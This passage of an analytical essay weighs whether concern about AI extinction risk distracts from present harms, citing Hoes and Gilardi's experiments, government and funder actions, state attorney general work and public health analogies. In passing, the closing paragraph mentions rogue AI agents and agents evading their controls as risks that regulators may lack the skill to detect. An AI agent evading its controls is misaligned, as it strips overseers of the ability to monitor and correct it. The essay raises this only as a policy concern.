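Five of the six changes are increases, and the other is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would produce three or four false positives, so they applied a stricter standard. The first increase met it, the fall narrowly missed it, and the other four increases were well short. The third experiment was larger and found no fall in impact. Its published figures imply that the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4.

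The results are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect on opinion, but they don't rule out a small one. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

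Participants in all groups worried more about present harms than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that people were more concerned about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who want action on extreme risks might be more effective if they started with harms voters already recognise.

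The experiments also leave open whether work on extreme risks would take time and staff away from present harms. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, but legislatures have limited time and agencies have limited staff. If a state attorney general has ten lawyers working on OpenAI and moves four of them from chatbot harms to rogue agents, the chatbot case will slow down even if the public cares about it as much as before. The participants also read five items once, which is very different from months of news coverage.

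The actions of governments and funders offer some evidence, though none of it is conclusive. In October 2023, five months after the open letter on extinction, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as extreme risks. Days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI that serves the public, much of it aimed at present harms. California enacted both SB 53 and SB 243 in autumn 2025. Its governor signed Adam's Law and 12 other bills to protect children online two days after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The legislature had passed Adam's Law before Coxon's posts, so it can't show how lawmakers behave once extinction dominates the news.

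State attorneys general have also worked on both present harms and extreme risks. The Iowa Attorney General's office led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Two months later, it sued the company over harm to children. This shows that one office can pursue both, but not how much more it would have done about either if it had worked on that one alone.

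Taking on a new threat has sometimes disrupted existing public health work, but not always. The smallpox programme of 2003 took staff away from routine work, while Nigeria's polio workers stopped Ebola with little sign of a setback against polio. They already had most of the skills that Ebola required. People who investigate deaths linked to chatbots may know how to obtain a company's records and question its safety tests, which would also help with rogue agents. But few of them will know how to tell whether an agent is evading its controls. An agency that takes on extreme risks without hiring people with that skill would have to divert its existing staff, and might do both jobs badly.
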